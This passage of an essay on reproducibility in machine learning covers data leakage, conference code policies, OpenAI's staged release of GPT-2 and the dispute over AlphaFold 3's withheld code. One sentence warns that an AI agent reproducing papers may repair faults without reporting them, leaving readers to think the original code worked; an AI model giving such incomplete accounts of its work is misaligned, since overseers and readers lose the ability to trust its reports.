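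Results also depended on which versions of the packages were installed. With the newest versions, one paper's code reproduced only seven of its 11 prediction files. The other four were off by a constant or by random amounts, but matched once Liu and Salganik installed the versions the author had used. Another paper's code did not set a seed, so its results changed with every run. A third paper needed five separate seeds because different packages generated their own random numbers.

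Every attempted repair also took a long time to test. The code for one paper of middling difficulty was a single program, but rebuilding its software took an hour and running it took several more. Liu and Salganik exchanged 28 emails with the paper's author. They spent roughly 80% of their time on a fifth of the manuscripts, and admit that their inexperience slowed the work.

One proposal is for journals to require authors to deposit their code, spend a fixed time, perhaps six hours, trying to reproduce each paper's results, and award a badge if they succeed. The fixed time would keep costs predictable. But authors with complicated code would be the least likely to try for the badge, so the papers that most need checking would often go unchecked.

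### Leakage

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) studied leakage, a type of error that even a perfect rerun would have missed. They focused on research that uses a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim, for instance that a disease is detectable from a scan. They gathered 22 reviews of such work from 17 fields. All of the reviews reported leakage, which affected 294 papers in total. Kapoor and Narayanan consider this a lower bound, since most of the reviewers had read only the papers and could not see mistakes in the code.

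They distinguish eight types:

| Type of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| No separate test set | Testing a model on the records it was trained on |
| Preparing the data before splitting them | Copying rare cases to balance the data, so that copies end up in both sets |
| Choosing variables with the test set | Keeping the variables that best predict the outcome in the whole dataset |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both sets |
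| Using a variable that gives away the answer | Predicting high blood pressure from whether a patient takes drugs for it |
| Training on the future | Testing a forecast on years before those in the training data |
| Related records | Images of the same patient appear in both sets |
| An unrepresentative test set | Leaving borderline cases out of a test for autism |

Choosing variables with the test set can make a model seem accurate even when the variables have no predictive value. Suppose a researcher has 100 patients, half of whom have a disease, and 1,000 yes-or-no variables generated by coin flips. A typical variable will match the diagnosis for about 50 patients, but the best will match it for about 66 by luck. If the researcher picks that variable using all 100 patients and then sets some of them aside as a test, the model will seem to be right about two thirds of the time, but it will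 be right only half the time on new patients.

Kapoor and Narayanan closely examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in top political science journals had reported that complex machine learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every paper they found that made this claim had leakage. When they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

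Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that authors answer 21 questions to show that their results do not depend on leakage. Later that year, 19 researchers, including both of them and Salganik, published a broader checklist called *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023). Its 32 items, in eight sections, cover every stage from the study's goals to the limits of its conclusions. It builds partly on the NeurIPS checklist but adds a question about which population a claim concerns. Researchers who write about machine learning methods often aim only for a higher score on a standard test, whereas scientists usually want to draw conclusions about all patients or all countries.

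REFORMS also requires a program that reproduces every result in the paper. Filling in the form may alert an author to leakage if they have never heard of it. But an author who misunderstands a question can give a reassuring answer, so referees need to compare the answers with the code.

### Does shared code hide unclear methods?

Raff and Farris think conferences should not force authors to submit code. They argue that word2vec's published code delayed the discovery that its paper described a different procedure. They call code a moral hazard because authors can leave awkward details to the program rather than explain them. Reading code closely enough to find a mismatch with the paper is harder than reading clear prose, so reviewers may check only that the code runs.

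Their other example is Adam, a popular method for adjusting a model during training. Many people have reimplemented it successfully, but neither the paper nor the code explained how the default settings were chosen. Researchers later found that changing one of these settings, or correcting some of the mathematics, could greatly improve results. This shows that code cannot replace an explanation, but it is not evidence that releasing the code did any harm. Raff and Farris say only that releasing the code provided no benefit in this case.

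Their argument that withholding code forces authors to write clearer papers is harder to accept. AI researchers withheld most of their code for years, and many of their papers were still unclear. Raff himself showed this in 2019, when he tried to reimplement the methods of 255 papers from their descriptions and succeeded with 63.5%. His success rate was 85% when the authors helped him and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau and colleagues point out that authors who trusted their results may have been readier to help. Even so, many papers apparently left out something a reader needed, and withholding code did not lead their authors to supply it. Raff and Farris stress that many of the papers he could not reimplement had released code, which suggests that releasing it did not make them clearer either.

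Other evidence more directly favours releasing code. In the SCORE programme, analysts precisely reproduced far more papers when they had code as well as data. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about undercounting is also an argument against Raff and Farris, because readers cannot find leakage that appears only in the code if the code is not released.

Raff later took a more cautious view of the 2022 paper. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024), which Farris also co-authored, reviews 101 papers on scientific rigour in machine learning. It places the 2022 paper among several opinion pieces that propose strategies "without evidence of effect". The 2022 paper's criticism of reviewers still seems right, but it is a reason to ask authors for a clear description as well as the code.

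### Rules and checks in 2026

NeurIPS's main rules have changed little since 2019. NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist and encourages them to upload code, ideally code that runs on its own. If it doesn't, they must explain why. The conference's ethics code also advises researchers to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct.

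ICLR, the third of the leading conferences, encourages authors to include a reproducibility statement but requires neither the statement nor code, according to López-Moreno and colleagues. ICML's 2019 policy went further than the other two conferences' policies in one respect, by stating that easy access to code would count in the decision on a paper.

Much of the code that authors do release would give a checker the same trouble that Liu and Salganik had. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined 1,008 code repositories linked from ICML 2024 papers. It found that 95% had a README, but only 39.2% had one of the two standard files that list the software a program needs. Some authors list the software elsewhere, so the share that list it at all is probably higher. NeurIPS specifically asks for these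 files, but its authors supplied them no more often than authors at ICML or ICLR, so asking without checking seems to have had little effect.

López-Moreno and colleagues want to move the checking to after publication, when there is no conference deadline. Independent researchers would choose a published paper, test its results and send a report to the journal or the publisher of the proceedings. If referees accepted the report, the paper would get a badge linking to the report. One badge would be for reproducing the results with the authors' code and another for reproducing them with newly written code. Writing new code would also test the paper's description, as Raff and Farris want. Referees would also review reports of failed attempts, and those they confirmed would appear with the paper.

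So far this is mostly a proposal, which would start with five to ten papers at one journal. The engineering journal *IEEE Access* has had a simpler scheme since 2025. It offers a badge to papers whose code runs and produces the described outputs, based on evidence the authors submit.

The volunteers' challenge is now an official part of NeurIPS. Bell and Kampman suggested a replication track in 2021, and Raff and Farris asked for reproducibility tracks in 2022. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* says that authors must first get their reproduction accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and can then present it at the conference, which opens in Sydney on 6 December 2026. The organisers say that a careful failure to reproduce a result is as valuable as a success. Official status gives researchers a better reason to do this work, but they still choose which papers to test, and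 most papers will go untested.

AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, might make it possible to check many more papers. The new track invites studies that use agents to reproduce papers or that test how well agents do this. Xu and Yang's automated reruns of political science papers were quick, but those papers mostly used regressions. For machine learning papers, an agent could do much of the work that delayed the *Socius* issue, such as finding the right version of each package, but someone would still have to pay for the computing power to train the models.

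López-Moreno and colleagues think agents are not yet reliable enough to replace human checkers, who can also be held accountable for their reports. They add that an agent told to rewrite the authors' code in another language has not tested the method independently, because it may copy the authors' mistakes. An agent may also fix a fault before it reaches the right answer, as Xu and Yang's software sometimes did. Unless it reports every repair, readers will think the original code worked.

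## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

In February 2019, a few months before NeurIPS first asked its authors for code, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but kept most of it private, saying it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. Machine learning researchers had come to expect one another to share their models, and this was the first prominent case of a laboratory refusing because of possible misuse.

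A year earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had asked in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* whether AI researchers should sometimes withhold or delay their findings for security reasons. Computer security researchers already did this, usually keeping a serious flaw secret until the software's makers had a chance to fix it. The 26 authors, three of whom worked at OpenAI, suggested several options to explore. Researchers could assess the risks before publishing, share some results only with trusted organisations, or let people use a system through a central provider without seeing how it worked. They didn't recommend any of these outright, and they warned against citing misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was commercial. They pointed to biologists' debate over experiments that make viruses more dangerous as a model for the discussion.

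### February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, it could continue for several paragraphs. In the best-known example, OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it wrote a news story featuring an invented biologist from the University of La Paz. It also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water. On familiar topics, about half of its attempts were reasonable, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

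OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. On 14 February it published a paper, the smallest version, and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset. OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that the field would have time to discuss the consequences.

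At that point OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions of the model and checking for misuse between releases.

| 2019 | Largest version public | Also released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four versions, part of the training data |
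| August | 774 million | A report, and a model agreement for sharing with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a program for detecting GPT-2's text |

(Early articles give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, because OpenAI had miscounted.)

Meanwhile OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with selected researchers. It named Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin as partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) summarised the terms. Partners had to report on their work every four weeks and send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. They could not publish without written approval from OpenAI, which could refuse only on safety grounds.

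The US government had failed to find anyone to run a similar scheme for the bird flu papers. OpenAI ran its own, which meant that it chose who would study its model and could block what they published. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access. Researchers would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published something unflattering.

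### How others reproduced the model

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation based on 42 interviews, gives the fullest account of what those groups did with their models.

In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model built to write fake news. They published the training code and the smaller versions, and gave the largest to researchers who emailed the lead author, Rowan Zellers. He vetted senders only by looking up their names on Google.

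In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing time, which Google gave him for free. OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain the risks, but didn't quite persuade him. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, argued that GPT-2 itself was probably not very harmful, but that it was important for laboratories to feel free to take their time with more dangerous systems later. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. He acknowledged in an *Addendum* that it performed significantly worse than GPT-2.

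The first real equivalent appeared on 22 August, when two students at Brown University put their own 1.5-billion-parameter model online. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the training cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again provided free. They adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the dataset from OpenAI's description, guessing at how OpenAI had cleaned it because the paper gave few details and its authors did not answer their emails. On most tests the model scored about as well as the original. The project was therefore also an independent check on OpenAI's paper, and a stricter one than rerunning OpenAI's code would have been. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports that people were still downloading the substitute dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

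In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject. Other companies cooperated with OpenAI. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs trained similar models but released nothing larger than OpenAI had, and the chipmaker Nvidia published the code for a much larger model without its weights. Google's gifts of computing time worked against OpenAI's staged release. One of the Brown students thought Google wanted to show off its chips, on which such models were then easiest to train.

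### Misuse and detection

OpenAI watched online forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but no working code and no plans that looked serious. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion. They couldn't rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who do not plan operations on public forums. They also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

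At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested how believable the model's news stories were. They had each version continue a *New York Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean ship, and showed each version's output to 200 people. Average credibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. One participant complained that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea, but none suggested that a machine had written what they read.

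The Middlebury researchers tried to turn GPT-2 into a propaganda tool. They trained copies of it further on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, and the copies soon produced text with the vocabulary and arguments of each ideology. Grover's detector caught much less of this text than of ordinary GPT-2 output. The team had not yet tested whether the propaganda would fool or persuade anyone.

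OpenAI's own detector correctly classified about 95% of passages when half were human and half came from the largest GPT-2. That is less useful than it sounds, because most text online in 2019 was human. If a share p of posts is machine-written and the detector is right with probability a on both kinds, the share of flagged posts that really are machine-written is

p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − a))

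With p = 0.01 and a = 0.95, this is about 16%, so about five out of six accusations would be false. With a = 0.999, it rises to 91%. OpenAI thought a deployed detector might need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. The detector was also less accurate on short posts, and needed about 70 words to reach even 90% accuracy.

### Publicity, secrecy and a rehearsal

Academic language researchers mostly disliked the February decision. According to Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, they complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to get attention. Packt Hub collected some of their tweets. Mark Riedl wrote that holding the model back inflated its importance and prevented anyone from replicating it.

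The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before researchers could, and had published only a list of general risks without a rigorous assessment. The criticism was fair. As with the botulinum toxin, secrecy made the claimed danger hard to test. Most of the evidence came out months later, and some of it suggested that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared.

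The publicity also worked against the secrecy. Leahy told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 seem magical and scary, which made copying it more attractive. Shevlane adds that a laboratory can hardly call its model uniquely dangerous without seeming to boast, because a powerful new ability brings both credit and suspicion.

EFF also argued that closed releases favour rich institutions. AI research was already concentrated in a few laboratories that could afford the computing power, and others might take OpenAI's decision as permission to share less. A well-funded attacker could also train a copy more easily than most university researchers, who lacked the means to do so. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that private sharing should not leave researchers with small budgets worse off, but four partnerships, each of which took a long time to negotiate, did little to prevent this.

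Zellers thought that withholding the model was more dangerous than releasing it, because researchers needed it to build defences. His team had found that the best detector of Grover's text was Grover itself. OpenAI's results partly undercut this argument, because its best detector was based on a different kind of model, which doesn't write text, and learned from samples of GPT-2's output. OpenAI had released such samples in May, and they are far more useful to someone building a detector than to a spammer. Researchers who wanted to study the model's biases or inner workings still needed the weights.

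OpenAI's defenders had two main replies. One was that a delay gives people time to prepare. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The other was that withholding GPT-2 was good practice. A senior OpenAI employee told Shevlane that withholding it was partly symbolic, and that if researchers did not change their habits while doing so still seemed like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered. Crootof (2019) added in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that a laboratory can release a model later but can never take it back. She acknowledged that this argument, taken far enough, would justify never releasing anything.

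The staged release did delay access to a model as capable as the largest GPT-2. Shevlane estimates that four to seven months passed before an attacker could have downloaded something similar, and calls the release a partial success. Defenders got data and a better understanding of the problem in that time, but not a reliable detector. The last stage achieved the least, since the Brown model had already been online for ten weeks when OpenAI released its largest model. OpenAI admitted in November that others had already published larger models, and said it had kept to its schedule partly to provide a complete test case.

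GPT-2's release was a weak test of whether staging prevents harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse at any stage, as one would expect whether caution had worked or there had been little to fear. The second explanation seems more likely because nothing obvious happened after August either, though ten weeks is a short time and the most capable attackers would have been the hardest to detect. GPT-2 wrote passable but unreliable prose, which offered little to a propagandist who could already hire writers.

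The case is better evidence about who can enforce a delay. Most companies went along with OpenAI, but two students with free computing time were enough to end the wait. The cost of training strongly affects how long a delay can last. GPT-3, the 2020 successor, was much more expensive to train, and more than two years passed before anyone openly published a comparable model. Crystallographers' hold periods did not depend on what rivals did, because an archive released the files on a fixed date.

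### From closed models to open ones

Irene Solaiman, lead author on OpenAI's report, later moved to Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks the ways of releasing a model by openness. The last column of the table below shows what an outsider can check under each.

| Release | What outsiders get | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected examples | Read the developer's claims |
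| Staged | Some versions now, others later | Test the versions already out and extrapolate |
| Hosted | A website or app on the developer's servers | Type in questions and judge the answers |
| API | A connection that lets other programs query the model | Run thousands of tests and sometimes train the model further |
| Downloadable | The model weights | Repeat tests on a fixed copy and examine its inner workings |
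| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and documentation | Search the data for test questions, or train the model again |

Staged release is hard to place in the order of methods because it is a schedule, and each stage can use any of the other methods. Developers can also restrict most kinds of access to approved users.

For someone checking a result, the big improvement is from API access to a downloadable model, because the developer can change or withdraw a model behind an API at any time. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reports that OpenAI gave researchers less than a week's notice before withdrawing Codex, a model that writes code. Anyone who had published results on Codex then had no way to reproduce them. A downloaded copy stays the same, so researchers can use it to check results years later.

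The developer also loses control of the model when it releases the weights. A company that runs the model on its own servers can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. Once people have the weights, they can remove the safety filters and pass on copies. Restricting downloads to approved users may not prevent this. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

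Solaiman found that developers mostly released their models openly until GPT-2, and that large companies then became more closed. They had other reasons besides fear of misuse. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. To explain this, OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models (quoted in Schmidt 2023, *Calling it shut on OpenAI*). Brundage and colleagues had warned about this mixture of motives, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one counted.

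### Release practice in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now offer their best public models through apps and paid APIs, and keep the weights private. They also have stronger models they have not released. A major release usually comes with a system card, a long document in which the company describes the tests it ran and the risks it found. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. OpenAI published a much shorter document of this kind, a model card, with GPT-2. Readers can learn from a card what the developer found, but they need access to the model to check it.

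Some outside testers get more access than customers do. For example, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested some companies' models before their release.

Other developers still publish weights, as Amazon did for its model Ergo on 1 December 2026. The best open-weight models are Chinese. They are some months behind the best closed models and far more expensive to run than GPT-2 was. In October the French company Mistral released the weights of a model with a trillion parameters, nearly 700 times as many as the largest GPT-2. Anyone may download it, but someone checking it without access to powerful computers will probably have to pay a company to run it.

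## AlphaFold 3: a journal waives its code rule

OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper itself, so no journal's code policy applied. Google DeepMind published its paper on AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, in *Nature* in May 2024. *Nature*'s policy was that authors should share their code, but it published this paper without any. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. *Nature* had printed a similar argument about another Google program in 2020.

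### The breast cancer exchange of 2020

In January 2020 Scott McKinney of Google Health and colleagues reported in *Nature* that, in some settings, their system read breast screening X-rays better than radiologists did. They did not release the code, explaining that the training code depended heavily on Google's internal tools and hardware.

Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, replied that nobody could reproduce the work from the description alone. The system combined three models, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues checked the original paper for six basic training settings for each. Of the 16 settings that applied, the paper left out eight and was unclear about another. Joelle Pineau, who had helped lead the NeurIPS programme, was a co-author of the reply.

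They accepted that patients' scans might have to stay private, but did not think this excused withholding the code. Google could have shown the code working on a small public dataset. It could also have published the system's prediction for each scan alongside the correct answer, so that others could recompute the accuracy. At a minimum, they wanted a few independent investigators to be able to see the data and verify the analysis.

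*Nature* printed the Google team's reply directly after Haibe-Kains and colleagues' critique. In it, the team supplied the missing settings. Any researcher could apply for the larger of the two datasets, and another group had already published results from it. The smaller one belonged to an American hospital system, so Google had no right to share it. The team said most of the unreleased code only moved data around Google's own computers and would be of little use to anyone else. It also declined to release the trained model, arguing that regulators would probably class it as a medical device, that its weights might reveal information about the patients, and that companies needed to earn money from such inventions.

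Google's answer on data is reasonable, but its answer on the model is less convincing. The worry is that a clinic might use an unapproved medical device on patients, and Google could have avoided that by letting a few outsiders test the model on new scans without giving them a copy. The critique got the missing settings published, so other researchers could try to build a similar system, but they still could not check Google's.

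### What AlphaFold 3 predicts

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind published with its code in 2021, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, and predicts where every atom sits when the molecules come together. It starts with randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step, as image generators do to turn noise into a picture. Most drugs work by binding to a protein, so these predictions are useful to drug companies.

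Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, tested the program on 428 known structures of a protein with a small molecule attached. They lined up the predicted and measured binding sites and calculated

RMSD = √( (1/n) × Σ dᵢ² )

where n is the number of atoms in the small molecule, leaving out hydrogen, and dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atom i. A prediction counted as correct if the result was under 2 ångströms, a little more than the length of a typical chemical bond. AlphaFold 3 did far better than the standard programs for this task, even though those could use the protein's measured structure and it could not. To avoid leakage, the team ran this test on a separate copy of the model, trained only on structures released by September 2019. The test structures all dated from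 2021 or later.

The paper discloses faults in the program. In 4.4% of cases, the program gave the small molecule the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It also sometimes predicts an orderly structure for parts of a protein that are actually floppy.

The dispute over AlphaFold 3 was about its code and weights. Privacy, which had complicated the breast cancer case, was not an issue because Abramson and colleagues trained the model on public databases. The main one was the Protein Data Bank, which crystallographers had filled under their compulsory deposit rule.

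### Publication without code

According to *Why AlphaFold 3 needs to be open source* (Johnson, 2024), *Nature* required authors to make materials, data and code "promptly available to readers without undue qualifications". But its editors reserved the right to decide whether authors had to release all of their code.

The paper appeared on 8 May 2024 with a long description of the method and pseudocode, an outline of the steps that a programmer would have to turn into working software. Readers could also use the program through a DeepMind website, but only for non-commercial purposes and for up to ten predictions a day (later 20). The site offered a fixed list of small molecules, so users could not enter a new drug candidate.

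The daily limit ruled out repeating some of the paper's own tests. For antibodies, Abramson and colleagues ran the program with 1,000 different random seeds on each of 71 complexes and kept the prediction that the program ranked highest. At one seed per request, an outsider would have needed

71 × 1,000 ÷ 10 = 7,100 days

or more than 19 years.

The reviewers did not have the code either. One of them, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, asked for it repeatedly. He told the editors that publishing without it would be a mistake, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. The editors then published the revised paper without showing it to him, although he contacted them several times.

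Within days, Dunbrack and nine other scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, wrote to the editors. Their letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, argued that the missing code had compromised peer review. They pointed out that the website could not make predictions for new drug-like molecules, which were central to the paper's claims, and that turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but objected that DeepMind had disclosed about as much as a company would in an announcement on its own website, and that *Nature* had presented this as a peer-reviewed result. Haibe-Kains signed the letter, as did at least three scientists who had written the 2020 critique with him.

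*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, responded in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She described the policy more loosely, as one that helps readers get data and code "upon reasonable request". She said the journal accepted that authors sometimes could not release code openly and weighed many factors, including "the potential implications for biosecurity". In such cases, it asked for alternatives such as pseudocode.

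By 14 May, after more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind researchers had announced on X that they would release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. On 22 May *Nature* defended its decision in an editorial, arguing that journals should work with private companies because they fund most of the world's research and seldom publish it in journals. Critics quoted by GEN called this a double standard, since *Nature* expects academics to provide their code. *Nature* treated the decision as an ordinary use of its editors' discretion, which leaves them free to make the same exception for another company.

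DeepMind released the code a few days before the deadline it had promised. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that DeepMind's owner set up in 2021, co-developed the program and dates the code's release to 11 November 2024. *Nature* added an *Addendum* with a link to the code two weeks later.

| What outsiders can get | May 2024 | November 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way to run the program | Website with a daily limit | Their own computers, if they have the weights | No change |
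| Code for making predictions | Pseudocode | Yes, for non-commercial use | Yes, for any use |
| Model weights | No | Academics, on request | Non-commercial users, on request |
| Training code | No | No | No |

DeepMind decides who gets the AlphaFold 3 weights. The University of Hong Kong tells its researchers in a guide, *AlphaFold 3*, that colleagues cannot share a copy, so each user has to apply for their own. Approved researchers can now run the model on new drug molecules, but without the training code they still have to trust that its developers kept the test structures out of the training data.

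### Commerce, biosecurity and cost

DeepMind gave a commercial reason from the start. Pushmeet Kohli, one of its vice presidents, told *Nature* that the company wanted scientists to have access while "not compromising Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery", as quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024). The restrictions fit this explanation. The website did not let users test new drug candidates, the molecules a rival drug company would most want to test, and the weights still may not be used for commercial work.

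The biosecurity explanation came from *Nature*, and DeepMind's own assessment contradicts it. DeepMind had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, published on the day of the announcement, Griffin, Howard and colleagues concluded that DeepMind could release the program safely, and that it did not materially raise the risk compared with similar tools that anyone could already get. They stressed that AlphaFold predicts the structures of molecules and does not design new ones. The website blocked a small number of viral proteins, but they presented this as an experiment in screening requests, meant for more powerful future models.

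They may have meant only that a release through the website was safe. But six months later DeepMind gave academics the weights, and people who run the program on their own computers can enter any viral protein. It would also have been odd to publish detailed pseudocode if the method had been dangerous. The advisers who wanted to restrict the bird flu papers had asked for the methods to be removed and the conclusions kept. Skipper, however, listed biosecurity among the things *Nature* considers in general and did not say that it had decided this case.

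In 2023 DeepMind published an earlier model in *Science*, AlphaMissense, which predicts which genetic mutations cause disease. It released the code but held back part of the model, saying in the paper that this was to prevent unsafe uses. Johnson thinks *Nature* should have demanded at least as much for AlphaFold 3. Researchers could then have rebuilt the model with some effort, while someone planning harm could not simply have downloaded it.

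Computing costs and the work of preparing the code are weaker explanations. Predictions on the website ran on Google's computers, which is a good reason for a daily limit, but if DeepMind had released the weights, users would have paid for their own computing. Preparing software for others to use also takes time, as Google's breast cancer team had suggested, and might justify a delay of some months. Neither explains why Dunbrack couldn't run the program during the review, since DeepMind could have raised the website's limit for him.

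Several groups trained their own versions of AlphaFold 3, so cost was less of an obstacle there than feared. Critics of the NeurIPS code policy had used cost to argue that sharing code was of little use, and Wankowicz and colleagues themselves worried that training was becoming too expensive for universities.

Only the commercial reason, therefore, accounts for most of what DeepMind did. It is a legitimate reason for a company to keep its code, but whether it justifies a journal waiving its rule depends on what would have happened if *Nature* had enforced it. If DeepMind had withdrawn the paper, the public might have got a short company report with no pseudocode. But within a week of publication, DeepMind agreed under pressure from a letter to release the model. *Nature* had more bargaining power before it accepted the paper, and could probably have obtained the same promise then.

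### How close the copies came

Outsiders could test some of the claims through the website. Arne Elofsson of Stockholm University, who had signed the letter, used it to enter CASP16, the 2024 round of a contest in which teams predict structures that nobody has yet published. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found AlphaFold 3 slightly better than AlphaFold 2 at predicting how proteins fit together, but the advantage disappeared when AlphaFold 2 made very many attempts at each structure. This was a fair independent test, with less favourable results than those in the AlphaFold 3 paper, but it could not settle the claims about new drugs.

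Other groups set out to rebuild the program from the paper. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) credits the dispute with prompting Boltz-1, a model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose code and weights anyone can use, even commercially. The Boltz-1 team posted its paper on 20 November 2024, nine days after DeepMind released its code, so the team must have done nearly all the work without that code.

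Wohlwend and colleagues, in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, compared it with AlphaFold 3 and with Chai-1, another model built along the same lines. AlphaFold 3 had a slight lead on overall accuracy, which they put down to extra training data on DNA and RNA. For proteins bound to other proteins or to small molecules, the differences were small enough to be chance. They also checked whether each model's best prediction was physically possible, for instance whether any atoms overlapped:

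| Model | Predictions that passed every physical check |
|---|---|
| Chai-1 | about 27% |
| Boltz-1 | 43% |
| AlphaFold 3 | about 58% |
| Boltz-1x, a later version of Boltz-1 | 97% |

Developers have an interest in showing that their model keeps up with AlphaFold 3, which has done better in tests by other people, particularly on antibodies. *Benchmarking AlphaFold and related deep learning approaches* reports that it generally beat both Boltz-1 and Chai-1 on antibodies and on T-cell receptors, which immune cells use to recognise infected cells. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes another benchmark, on which AlphaFold 3 correctly predicted how an antibody attaches to its target in 47.9% of cases, well ahead of the other models. Boltz-2, released in 2025, narrowed the gap but remains slightly less accurate, according to *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody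 binding prediction*. Boltz-2 can also estimate how strongly a small molecule binds, which AlphaFold 3 cannot.

The copies came close to AlphaFold 3 for most kinds of molecule but fell short on antibodies. These results are good evidence that the method works as the paper describes. Rebuilding a model, as the Brown students did with GPT-2, is in one way a stricter check than rerunning the original code, but only AlphaFold 3 can be used to confirm the paper's exact scores.

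Researchers also rebuilt AlphaFold 2, whose code was public. That weakens the support Raff and Farris might find here for their view that withholding code forces others to test the description. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group at Columbia University and its collaborators made a version of AlphaFold 2 that others could train, called OpenFold, and used it to study how the program learns. They found, for example, that it could roughly predict one of the two main building patterns of proteins after training only on the other. The main harm from withholding AlphaFold 3's code seems to have been delay and duplicated work, as several teams spent months writing much the same software.

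### Leaving the danger out of the training data

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and several partners handled a biosecurity risk differently when they released Evo 2, a model of DNA, in February 2025. They trained it on trillions of letters of DNA from all kinds of organisms, and it can generate new sequences as well as evaluate existing ones. This makes it closer to a design tool than AlphaFold 3, so misuse is a more serious worry.

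Its makers left viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi out of the training data. They then released nearly everything, including the weights, the training code and the data. The model does poorly on the missing viruses, as they intended, so it is of little help to people who study those viruses to make vaccines. Other researchers can check every other claim in full, and even retrain the model, without asking permission.

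The protection is also limited because the viruses' sequences are in public databases. Later research found that people with the weights can restore some of the missing ability by training the model further on viruses of the excluded kind.

### Open and closed models in 2026

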